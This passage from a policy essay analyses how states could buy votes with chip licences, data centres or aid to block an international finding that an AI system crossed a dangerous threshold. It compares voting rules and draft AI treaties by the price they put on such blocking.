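The last group shows that even rich governments can have something to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, used to have standing permission to ship American chipmaking tools to their factories in China. They now depend on annual licences, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. But Seoul has many other interests at stake with Washington, and its voters might object if it gave up a safety measure to help two companies.

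The buyer would probably ask for as little as possible, such as a delay like the one IMO members gave the shipping fee. In the AI case, a member could ask for another round of tests, which would be a respectable request because specialists can honestly disagree about whether a test measures a dangerous capability or just familiarity with the test. A paid request for more tests would look the same as a sincere one, and the buyer might need a delay of only a few months.

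A renewable licence helps to enforce the bargain. Suppose a member's companies need new chips every year for four years, and each year's shipment is worth $50 million to the country in profits, taxes and jobs. If the buyer approves all four shipments before the first vote, the member has nothing left to lose and can vote as it likes. If it approves one a year, shortly before each annual vote, the member has three more shipments at stake in the first vote:

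First vote: 3 × $50 million = $150 million

Second vote: 2 × $50 million = $100 million

Third vote: 1 × $50 million = $50 million

Fourth vote: nothing

The buyer therefore has to keep offering the prospect of further licences. This suits a dispute over a threshold finding, because sponsors who lose a vote can bring the finding back. Yearly approval also protects the member, because it receives its first chips before it votes and doesn't have to trust the buyer for the whole amount, unlike India, which had to.

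The US already grants some chip permissions that are short or revocable. According to the Wall Street Journal report, G42 can buy chips freely for at least nine months. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that chips can go to the UAE without a licence only if every final recipient and user is on a government list, so Washington could end a company's access by removing its name. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May 2026 does not require genuine data centre operators to stop using certain chips "until further notice", but it does not define which operators count as genuine (Holland & Knight, 2026). Anyone running such a data centre has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

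The payment might also give the recipient its own reason to oppose a halt. A halt that forbade training more powerful systems or restricted chip sales could make a country's new data centre less valuable. Once the data centre was running, the country's government might vote against the finding without any further offer. A promise to deliver chips next year could also depend on the finding being rejected, without anyone saying so, because a halt might make delivery illegal. Payment would then depend on the result rather than on how the country voted, so a secret ballot would not prevent it. The recipient has these reasons to oppose a halt only if the halt would limit what it wants to do. A data centre that runs existing models could become more valuable if the halt stopped anyone from building better ones.

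### What would give the deal away

A large chip deal used to buy a vote would look like a normal commercial project, even to the many people who knew about it. The supplier, the data centre's operator, its bank and at least two governments would each see part of the deal, and anyone with satellite pictures could watch the building go up. The operator would have wanted the licence anyway, and only a few officials would need to know why it was granted in the week before a vote.

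The pattern of licences would reveal more than any single licence. Researchers could compare countries' chip imports before, during and after their terms on the body, as Kuziemko and Werker did with aid to members of the Security Council. They could also check whether members that opposed the finding received more chips than similar members that supported it. But with only 35 members and a handful of votes, such a study would detect only a very large effect, and it would come years after the finding had failed.

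Analysts would notice an exception to a published rule sooner than a favour granted through case-by-case review. Under a tier system, for instance, they could ask why a country received more chips than its tier allowed. The American rules now rely heavily on case-by-case review, so there are fewer fixed standards to judge a decision against. Congress can question officials about particular licences, as it did about the UAE. The best evidence of a deal would probably still come from an insider, such as a minister who resigned or a diplomat whose cable leaked.

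### Who would bid for and against the finding

If only one of the two leading AI powers opposed the finding, the other could try to buy votes for it. China could offer computing centres, training and models to governments that Washington was pressing to vote no. Washington might even try to buy China's vote by allowing chip sales. Since January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

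If the United States and China both opposed the finding, neither would have to outbid the other for votes. In the earlier 35-member example, removing a rival that would spend $100 million cuts the price of blocking from about $531 million to $180 million. The two countries could also divide the work, with the United States approaching governments that need American chips and China approaching those that rely on Chinese finance.

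Both countries might well oppose a finding, because a halt would most set back those with the most advanced AI. Either could favour a finding, however, if it feared that the other was about to pull ahead. They almost never vote alike in the Human Rights Council, but that record gives little guidance because their interests probably differ more on human rights than they would on a halt. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. Closer contact could help them agree on a halt or on blocking one.

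The remaining bidders would be governments that wanted the finding but had less to offer. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom could promise aid or trade access, but far fewer advanced chips than the United States. They would also have to decide who paid. Suppose 20 governments would each gain $30 million from the finding, and matching the blocker's offers would cost $200 million. Together they would gain $600 million, but no government would spend $200 million alone to gain $30 million. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay $10 million, but each would do better if the others covered its share.

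The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in The Logic of Collective Action in 1965. Governments can sometimes overcome it. A government that expects the whole effort to fail without its $10 million has good reason to pay, and the European Union can make one offer on behalf of 27 countries. Two powers that both opposed the finding could also be tempted to leave the buying to each other, but that would matter less because either would probably have enough at stake to pay for the whole block alone.

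### Limits of AI goods as payment

Few countries can use a large data centre, because it needs a great deal of reliable electricity, fast network connections and billions of dollars. This is why chip diplomacy has centred on places like the Gulf. A buyer would probably do better to offer a low-income member money. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that WAICO's newer members include Togo and Sudan. For governments like these, a licence for advanced chips would be worth far less than debt relief. AI goods could therefore win some of the 12 or 18 members a blocker needs, but probably not all.

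Most suppliers are also private companies. Washington can allow Nvidia to sell chips to a country but can't easily make Nvidia offer a discount. Nor can it make Microsoft build a data centre where there are no customers. A data centre takes years to build, while the vote may be months away. China has more influence over its companies and owns the banks that finance many of its projects abroad, so its promises of investment would probably be more credible, though the United States has the stronger position in advanced chips.

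Recipients can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers outside China were already turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A government that can download a good model for free won't sell its vote for access to a slightly better one. But open-weight models are a poor substitute for chips, because running them for a whole country takes a lot of computing power. They may even make chips more attractive as payment, because more countries will have models to run.

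## Voting rules that raise the price of blocking an AI finding

The number of governments a leading AI state would have to pay to block a finding depends on who decides and what voting rule they use. Under the most detailed draft agreement on AI, neither the United States nor China would have to pay anyone, because each could block a decision alone.

### Who decides in the draft agreements

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning every AI training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that AI much smarter than humans would most likely end in catastrophe if built with present methods. Under their draft, a Coalition Technical Body would monitor runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, supervised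 by an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that they might remain the only ones.

An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's 15-member council would consist of the Security Council's five permanent members, without their vetoes, and ten rotating members.

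| Decision | November 2025 draft | Earlier draft |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval |
| Pause a run that looks dangerous | Technical body decides, but either council member can veto | Agency decides |
| Keep an emergency limit beyond 30 days | Both council members must agree | Majority of council members voting |
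| Inspect a suspected site | Both council members must agree | Majority of the council |
| Appoint the technical staff's head | Both council members must agree | Two thirds of the council |

In the November draft, the closest thing to a threshold finding is the technical body's order to pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. The United States could veto that order for an American run. It could also block a ruling that it had broken the agreement, because the council decides that by consensus too.

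The same rule protects limits already in force. Neither power could raise the ceiling on training without the other, and inspectors from both sides must approve each monitored run. A leading state that wanted to go ahead would have to buy its main rival's consent, and small states would have no votes to sell. The draft bans the largest runs whatever the resulting system can do, so for those there would be no finding to block.

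A fixed ceiling on computing becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ now. The draft restricts research to slow this decline. Any progress that still occurred would call for a lower ceiling, which either power could veto.

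Under the earlier draft, a blocker would not have to buy many votes. Suppose the head of the technical staff lowers the ceiling in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council members voting approve it, so eight noes out of 15 would end it. The council also needs two thirds of its members for a quorum, so if six stayed away, it couldn't vote and the change would lapse. At $10 million a member, buying six absences would cost $60 million, compared with $80 million for eight noes.

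*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) would leave the judgement to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. No council would vote on the finding. However, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country. A finding against an American model could then depend on American officials, whom the US government could influence without side payments.

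Vote buying could also affect when a halt ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. All parties would have to agree to those conditions. If they couldn't, the agreement would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. Finke assumes that the 32 NATO members and China sign, so one bought refusal out of 33 could be enough to end the limits. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide if unanimity looks too unlikely. By contrast, the November draft runs indefinitely, and its limits stay unless the whole council agrees to relax them.

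Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has no voting rule yet. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails", including checks on developers by independent experts, but names no body that would decide whether a developer had breached them.

### What an abstention is worth

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The table shows how many of the 23 yes votes Iran's supporters would have needed to change to defeat the resolution under the Board's rule and four others.

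| Rule | Changed to no | Changed to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (the actual rule) | 10 | 20 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 6 | 18 |
| At least 18 yes votes | 6 | 6 |
| Stands unless 18 members vote to reject it | 15 | Impossible |
| Stands unless 24 members vote to reject it | 21 | Impossible |

Under the actual rule, the vote would have tied 13 to 13 if ten yes voters had switched to no, or 3 to 3 if twenty had abstained. If the rule had required 18 yes votes, six yes voters abstaining would have left the resolution one vote short.

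A government can usually sell an abstention more easily than a no vote, because abstaining doesn't require it to oppose the evidence. Suppose a no vote costs $10 million and an abstention $4 million. Under the actual rule, the cheapest way to block the resolution is to buy twenty abstentions for $80 million. If the resolution had needed 18 yes votes, six abstentions would have been enough, for $24 million. That fixed threshold would have cut the price of blocking by more than two thirds, even though 18 of 35 sounds like the same simple majority.

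The fixed threshold is meant to stop a handful of members from adopting a finding while everyone else abstains. But it would also have defeated the Board's 2011 finding against Syria, which got only 17 yes votes, even if nobody had bought a vote. A body could get some of the same protection by counting only votes cast and requiring at least, say, 12 yes votes. Under that rule, Iran's supporters in September 2026 would have needed 12 abstentions, at a cost of $48 million, or 10 no votes.

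### Prices under different rules

The next table changes one rule at a time in the 35-member body from the earlier price calculations. Under the starting rules, a finding needs 18 yes votes. Each member wants $10 million to vote against its judgement, and every member can be bought. In the middle column, a rival that wants the finding adopted will spend up to $100 million and bids last. The last column shows what a lone buyer would pay for the votes needed to pass a false finding. All prices are in millions of dollars.

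| Rule | Blocking, one buyer | Blocking, with a rival | False finding, one buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 yes votes needed | 120 | 420 | 240 |
| 18 yes votes needed | 180 | 531 | 180 |
| 12 yes votes needed | 240 | 642 | 120 |
| Staff finding stands unless 24 members reject it | 240 | 642 | 120 |
| Staff finding stands unless all 35 reject it | 350 | 3,850 | 10 |
| Majority in each of five groups needed to adopt | 40 | 245 | 200 |
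| Majority in each of five groups needed to reject | 200 | 1,225 | 40 |
| Members drawn by lot from 175, paid before the draw | 1,580 | 2,722 | 1,580 |
| Publishing concessions adds $5 million to each price | 270 | 675 | 270 |

Lowering the adoption threshold makes it more expensive to block a finding and cheaper to buy a false one. If adoption takes *q* votes, a blocker has to buy 36 − *q* members, while someone who wants a false finding adopted has to buy *q*. Each vote taken off the threshold therefore adds $10 million to the cost of blocking and cuts the cost of a false finding by the same amount.

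False findings matter because a state could use one to halt a rival that was about to overtake it. The state could pay for a finding that the rival's system had crossed the threshold, and a voting threshold of 12 would make that cost half as much as blocking a true finding. The state might not need to bribe anyone who judges the evidence. Finke considers relaxing limits after a period without AI-related incidents, and warns that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose.

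If the halt applied to every country, a false finding would also stop the state that bought it, so the leading state would have less reason to buy one than a state that had fallen behind. If the halt applied only to the system in the finding, a state could buy a false finding against a rival's system and keep working on its own.

### Findings that stand unless members reject them

A body can have its staff make the finding and leave governments only the power to overturn it. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 the new Investigation and Identification Team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017. That conclusion didn't need a vote, so members that disliked it could only try to pass a decision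 of their own.

Three months later, the OPCW's Executive Council voted on a demand that Syria put matters right. The demand needed 28 yes votes out of 41 and got 29. Paying two of the yes voters to abstain would have blocked the demand, but it would not have changed the finding.

In the 35-member body, a buyer needs 24 members either to block a finding that requires 12 yes votes or to overturn a staff finding with 24 votes. Members can block the first kind of finding by abstaining or staying away, but overturning a staff finding requires all 24 to vote openly against it. A delay like the one that stalled the IMO's shipping fee would also leave the staff finding in force.

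Reverse consensus makes a finding as hard to block as a voting rule can, because every member has to vote to reject it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used it since 1995. Panels, usually of three people, rule on trade disputes, and the membership adopts a panel's report unless every member agrees not to or one side appeals. Before 1995, adoption needed consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against it. Now it would have to persuade every other member, including the government that won, and no government has ever managed that.

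Blocking a finding is harder than the $3.85 billion in the table suggests. That figure assumes the blocker can buy all 35 members, but a rival with a seat would vote for the finding, and paying the others would no longer block it.

Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, reach a similar rule by asking how to design a committee that an outsider can't profitably bribe. They conclude that the committee should need unanimity to do what the outsider wants. If the outsider wants a finding rejected, that means reverse consensus, where the finding stands unless every member votes to reject it.

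Governments got round the WTO's reverse consensus rule because appointments to its Appellate Body still need ordinary consensus. The United States blocked those appointments until, in December 2019, too few members were left to hear cases. A panel's report can't take effect until the Appellate Body has dealt with any appeal, so a losing government could then stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a dispute over nickel exports. Anyone trying to block an AI finding under reverse consensus would look for a similar weak point, such as the budget or staff appointments.

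### The sanctions that came back in 2025

The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 is the closest real case to a reversed default on a disputed nuclear matter. Security Council Resolution 2231 had lifted the sanctions in 2015 as part of the nuclear deal. It also provided that if a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a new resolution to keep them lifted.

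France, Germany and the United Kingdom made that complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted yes, nine members voted no and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months failed by the same count, and the sanctions returned. Arms Control Today attributes their return to the failure of the United States and Iran to agree on how to restore the deal.

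Iran's supporters were five votes short of the nine they needed to keep sanctions lifted. Buying five votes would not have helped, because Britain, France and the United States could each have vetoed the resolution. Sanctions would return unless the resolution passed, so the veto helped the states accusing Iran. If restoring sanctions had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it without paying for any votes.

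An earlier attempt shows the danger of a default that is so easy to trigger. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the nuclear deal in 2018, tried to use the same procedure. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, and most governments ignored the declaration. The procedure had no inspectors or judges to decide whether a complaint was justified, so the only protection against a bad one was other governments' refusal to recognise it.

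Governments can also defeat a sound complaint by refusing to accept the outcome. Russia and China did not accept that UN sanctions on Iran had legally returned in 2025. A reversed default, under which a finding stands unless members vote to reject it, can get a finding adopted over a great power's objection. Carrying it out still depends on governments that may have been paid to ignore it or may simply prefer to.

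A threshold finding would need a stricter check on what triggers the reversed default than Resolution 2231 had. At the WTO, a complaint alone can't trigger reverse consensus, because a panel must first hear the evidence and write a report. If the reversed default applied only to findings by technical staff, the $10 million in the table would not be enough to buy a false finding, because the buyer would also have to corrupt the staff.

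### Drawing members by lot

Much of the buying described so far takes time. Japan recruited members to the whaling commission over years, and a data centre takes years to build. If a body chose its voting members by lot shortly before each vote, a buyer would not know in advance which governments to target. The WTO's Appellate Body did something similar on a small scale when it assigned each appeal to three of its seven members by a method meant to be unpredictable.

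Suppose 175 countries belong to the agreement and a draw picks 35 of them to vote. A buyer that has to pay before the draw, at $10 million per country, can guarantee 18 no votes only by paying 158 countries, all but 17, for a total of $1.58 billion. Paying 105 countries would cost $1.05 billion and give it roughly a nine in ten chance of a majority.

The price falls back to $180 million if the buyer can make its offers conditional on being drawn. It could promise all 175 governments a reward if they are drawn and vote no, or wait for the draw and then call 18 of those selected. A short interval between the draw and the vote helps, but governments can talk in an afternoon, and the buyer may already have a reputation for rewarding its friends. Drawing lots therefore works better against slow payments than against quick promises or threats.

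Keeping the members' names secret would help more. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, a buyer that doesn't know who sits on the committee has to pay everyone it has bribed, because no expert has a reason to admit they aren't a member. Academic journals hide reviewers' names in the same way. A panel of technical reviewers could also do this, but governments could hardly do so in a public vote meant to bind them.

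Choosing countries by lot might also produce a group of 35 without the United States or China, or without any government that can judge the tests. Reserving seats for the leading powers would solve that, but a vote buyer would then know in advance who held those seats.

### Majorities in separate groups

Some bodies divide their members into groups and require a majority in each. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals already controlled by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. That vote must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Neither group can impose limits on the other, which makes the treaty safer to join.

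Requiring a majority in every group makes blocking cheap. If 35 members sit in five groups of seven and a finding needs four yes votes in every group, a blocker has to buy only four members of one group, for $40 million. The blocker would pick the group with the poorest members or the most doubters.

Blocking becomes expensive if rejecting a finding requires a majority in each of the same groups. The blocker then needs four members in each of the five groups, which costs $200 million. If it has a rival, the price rises to $1.23 billion. The rival can save the finding by breaking the blocker's majority in the weakest group, so the blocker has to defend every group against the rival's whole budget.

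The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a rule of this kind. When its expert commission recommends approving a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the council members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the council's groups. If the council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved. This rule protects mining companies' applications, but the same design could protect a finding that a halt should begin.

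This works only if the groups differ. If all five groups contained governments that depended on the same country for chips, a buyer could use the same offer in each. Regional groups would be easy to agree on, but groups based on who supplies a country's computing power would better separate one buyer's clients from the rest.

### Publishing concessions

The body could also require members to disclose what they receive. A useful rule would cover aid, loans, debt relief and chip licences from a year before a vote to two years after, to catch delayed payments. It would have to apply to the giver as well as the recipient, because each might leave out a payment that the other reported. The United States would need to change its rule that keeps export licence applications confidential.

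Publishing each member's vote raises the price of blocking a finding if citizens punish a government that seems to have sold its vote. If that adds $5 million, which is a guess, to what each member wants for its vote, blocking costs $270 million with one buyer and $675 million with a rival. The increase could be close to zero in a country where the press is not free or where nobody follows the body's work, and a buyer would look for members in such countries.

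Publishing the register before the vote would show members who else had received offers, giving the buyer the discount that Louis-Sidois and Musolff found. Publishing it afterward would avoid this and still let citizens judge what their government had received.

Requiring members to justify their votes would probably be easier to enforce. Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest requiring a demanding report from committee members who vote the way an outside buyer wants, since the buyer then has to pay for that effort as well. Governments have staff to write reports, so the work would add little to the price of a vote. But specialists could check the technical reasons given for a no vote, and a government with no real objection to the evidence might have trouble inventing one. Members could still share a text written by the buyer.

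### When the experts are for sale

If staff make the decision instead of governments, a buyer has to influence the staff. Name-Correa and Yildirim mention the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress replaced in 1975 because it seemed to favour the industry it regulated. In 2007 Barack Obama, then a presidential candidate, said that the industry had captured the commission's successor too. AI evaluators would be exposed to the same influence. Many of the people able to judge an advanced system have worked for the companies that build them, or might like to, so a company could influence them by offering a future job, which doesn't look like a bribe.

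Name-Correa and Yildirim's model gives an idea of how many experts a panel needs. Every expert in it can see whether the outsider's proposal would do good or harm, but some care more about money than others do. Let *v* be what the outsider gains if the panel gives in, *S* the largest public gain or loss at stake, and *μ* the weight that the average expert gives to a dollar of personal gain compared with a dollar of public benefit. If all experts are equally corruptible and the panel must be unanimous to give the outsider what it wants, bribery stops paying once the panel has

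*μv*/*S*

members. With *v* at $400 million, *S* at $100 million and *μ* at 4, that is 16 members. If corruptibility varies a great deal between experts, far fewer may be enough. Under the distribution that Name-Correa and Yildirim use as an example, the number is the square root of 16, or four, because the buyer has to satisfy the most honest member and doesn't know which one that is. A single anonymous expert would also be safe if the buyer knew only that the expert came from a pool of at least 16.

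In the model, an expert who thinks a decision would do great harm needs a large bribe to support it, but a small bribe is enough for one who thinks the case is evenly balanced. The first AI system to reach a threshold will probably be close to it, so a small bribe may be enough to sway its evaluators.

Name-Correa and Yildirim conclude that the panel should be larger, or its members better protected, when threats are possible. A government has many ways to threaten an evaluator who is one of its citizens.

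Governments can also remove experts. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani. The vote was 48 to 7, and the 43 abstentions didn't count against dismissal because the rule required two thirds of the votes cast. Washington accused Bustani of bad management. He said the real reason was that his efforts to bring Iraq under the agency's inspections conflicted with American plans for war there. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

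The November draft gives the technical body little protection from pressure. Its Executive Council appoints the body's head for four years, can recall that person and sets the budget. The need for consensus would at least prevent Washington or Beijing from acting alone to dismiss the head, but either could block a second term. A single long term would remove that source of pressure, and a budget fixed for several years would remove another.

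### Rules that powerful states would accept

The rules that make vote buying hardest also give powerful states the least control, and those states may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues say that the permanent members of the Security Council and other powerful countries would join only if the agreement served their security and economic interests. This risk is the best argument for the vetoes, because without the United States and China, a finding could not halt most of the world's advanced AI development, even if the other members had voted honestly.

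In September 2026, every G20 member backed an American approach that favors existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). China and Russia were among them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Britain hopes to get the Manchester Compact through the G20 in 2027, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that this will require support from both Washington and Beijing.

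Governments would also resist handing the decision to experts. Finke expects them to see a binding expert council as a limit on their sovereignty, partly because they may weigh risks such as unemployment and loss of control differently from the council. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would therefore propose the conditions for relaxing limits, and the parties would approve them.

Powerful states have sometimes accepted rules that prevented them from blocking decisions. The United States and the European Union agreed to reverse consensus at the WTO because each expected to win cases as well as lose them. A leading AI state might do the same if it feared its rival's next system more than a halt to its own. Russia and China accepted a reversed default on sanctions in 2015, but that was easier because the sanctions would fall on Iran.

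One compromise would let a staff finding start a short halt that no government could veto. The 30-day emergency limits in both MIRI's draft and the earlier treaty come close to this, although the November draft still gives either power a general veto over the technical body. A false finding would delay a developer by a month, which a government might tolerate. But if the halt then lapsed unless members voted to extend it, a blocker would have a month to buy votes or pay members to stay away. If the halt instead continued until 24 of 35 members voted to end it, the blocker would have to secure all 24 votes.

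A member can also leave, which limits how much any rule can raise the price of blocking. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The November draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Suppose that leaving would cost a state $1 billion in lost trade and goodwill. It would pay $531 million to block a finding, but not the $3.85 billion that reverse consensus might require, so it would leave instead. The finding would stand, but it would no longer bind the state it was meant to stop once the notice period ended. Other governments would still have months of warning, whereas a bought vote can leave them believing that the threshold has not been crossed.
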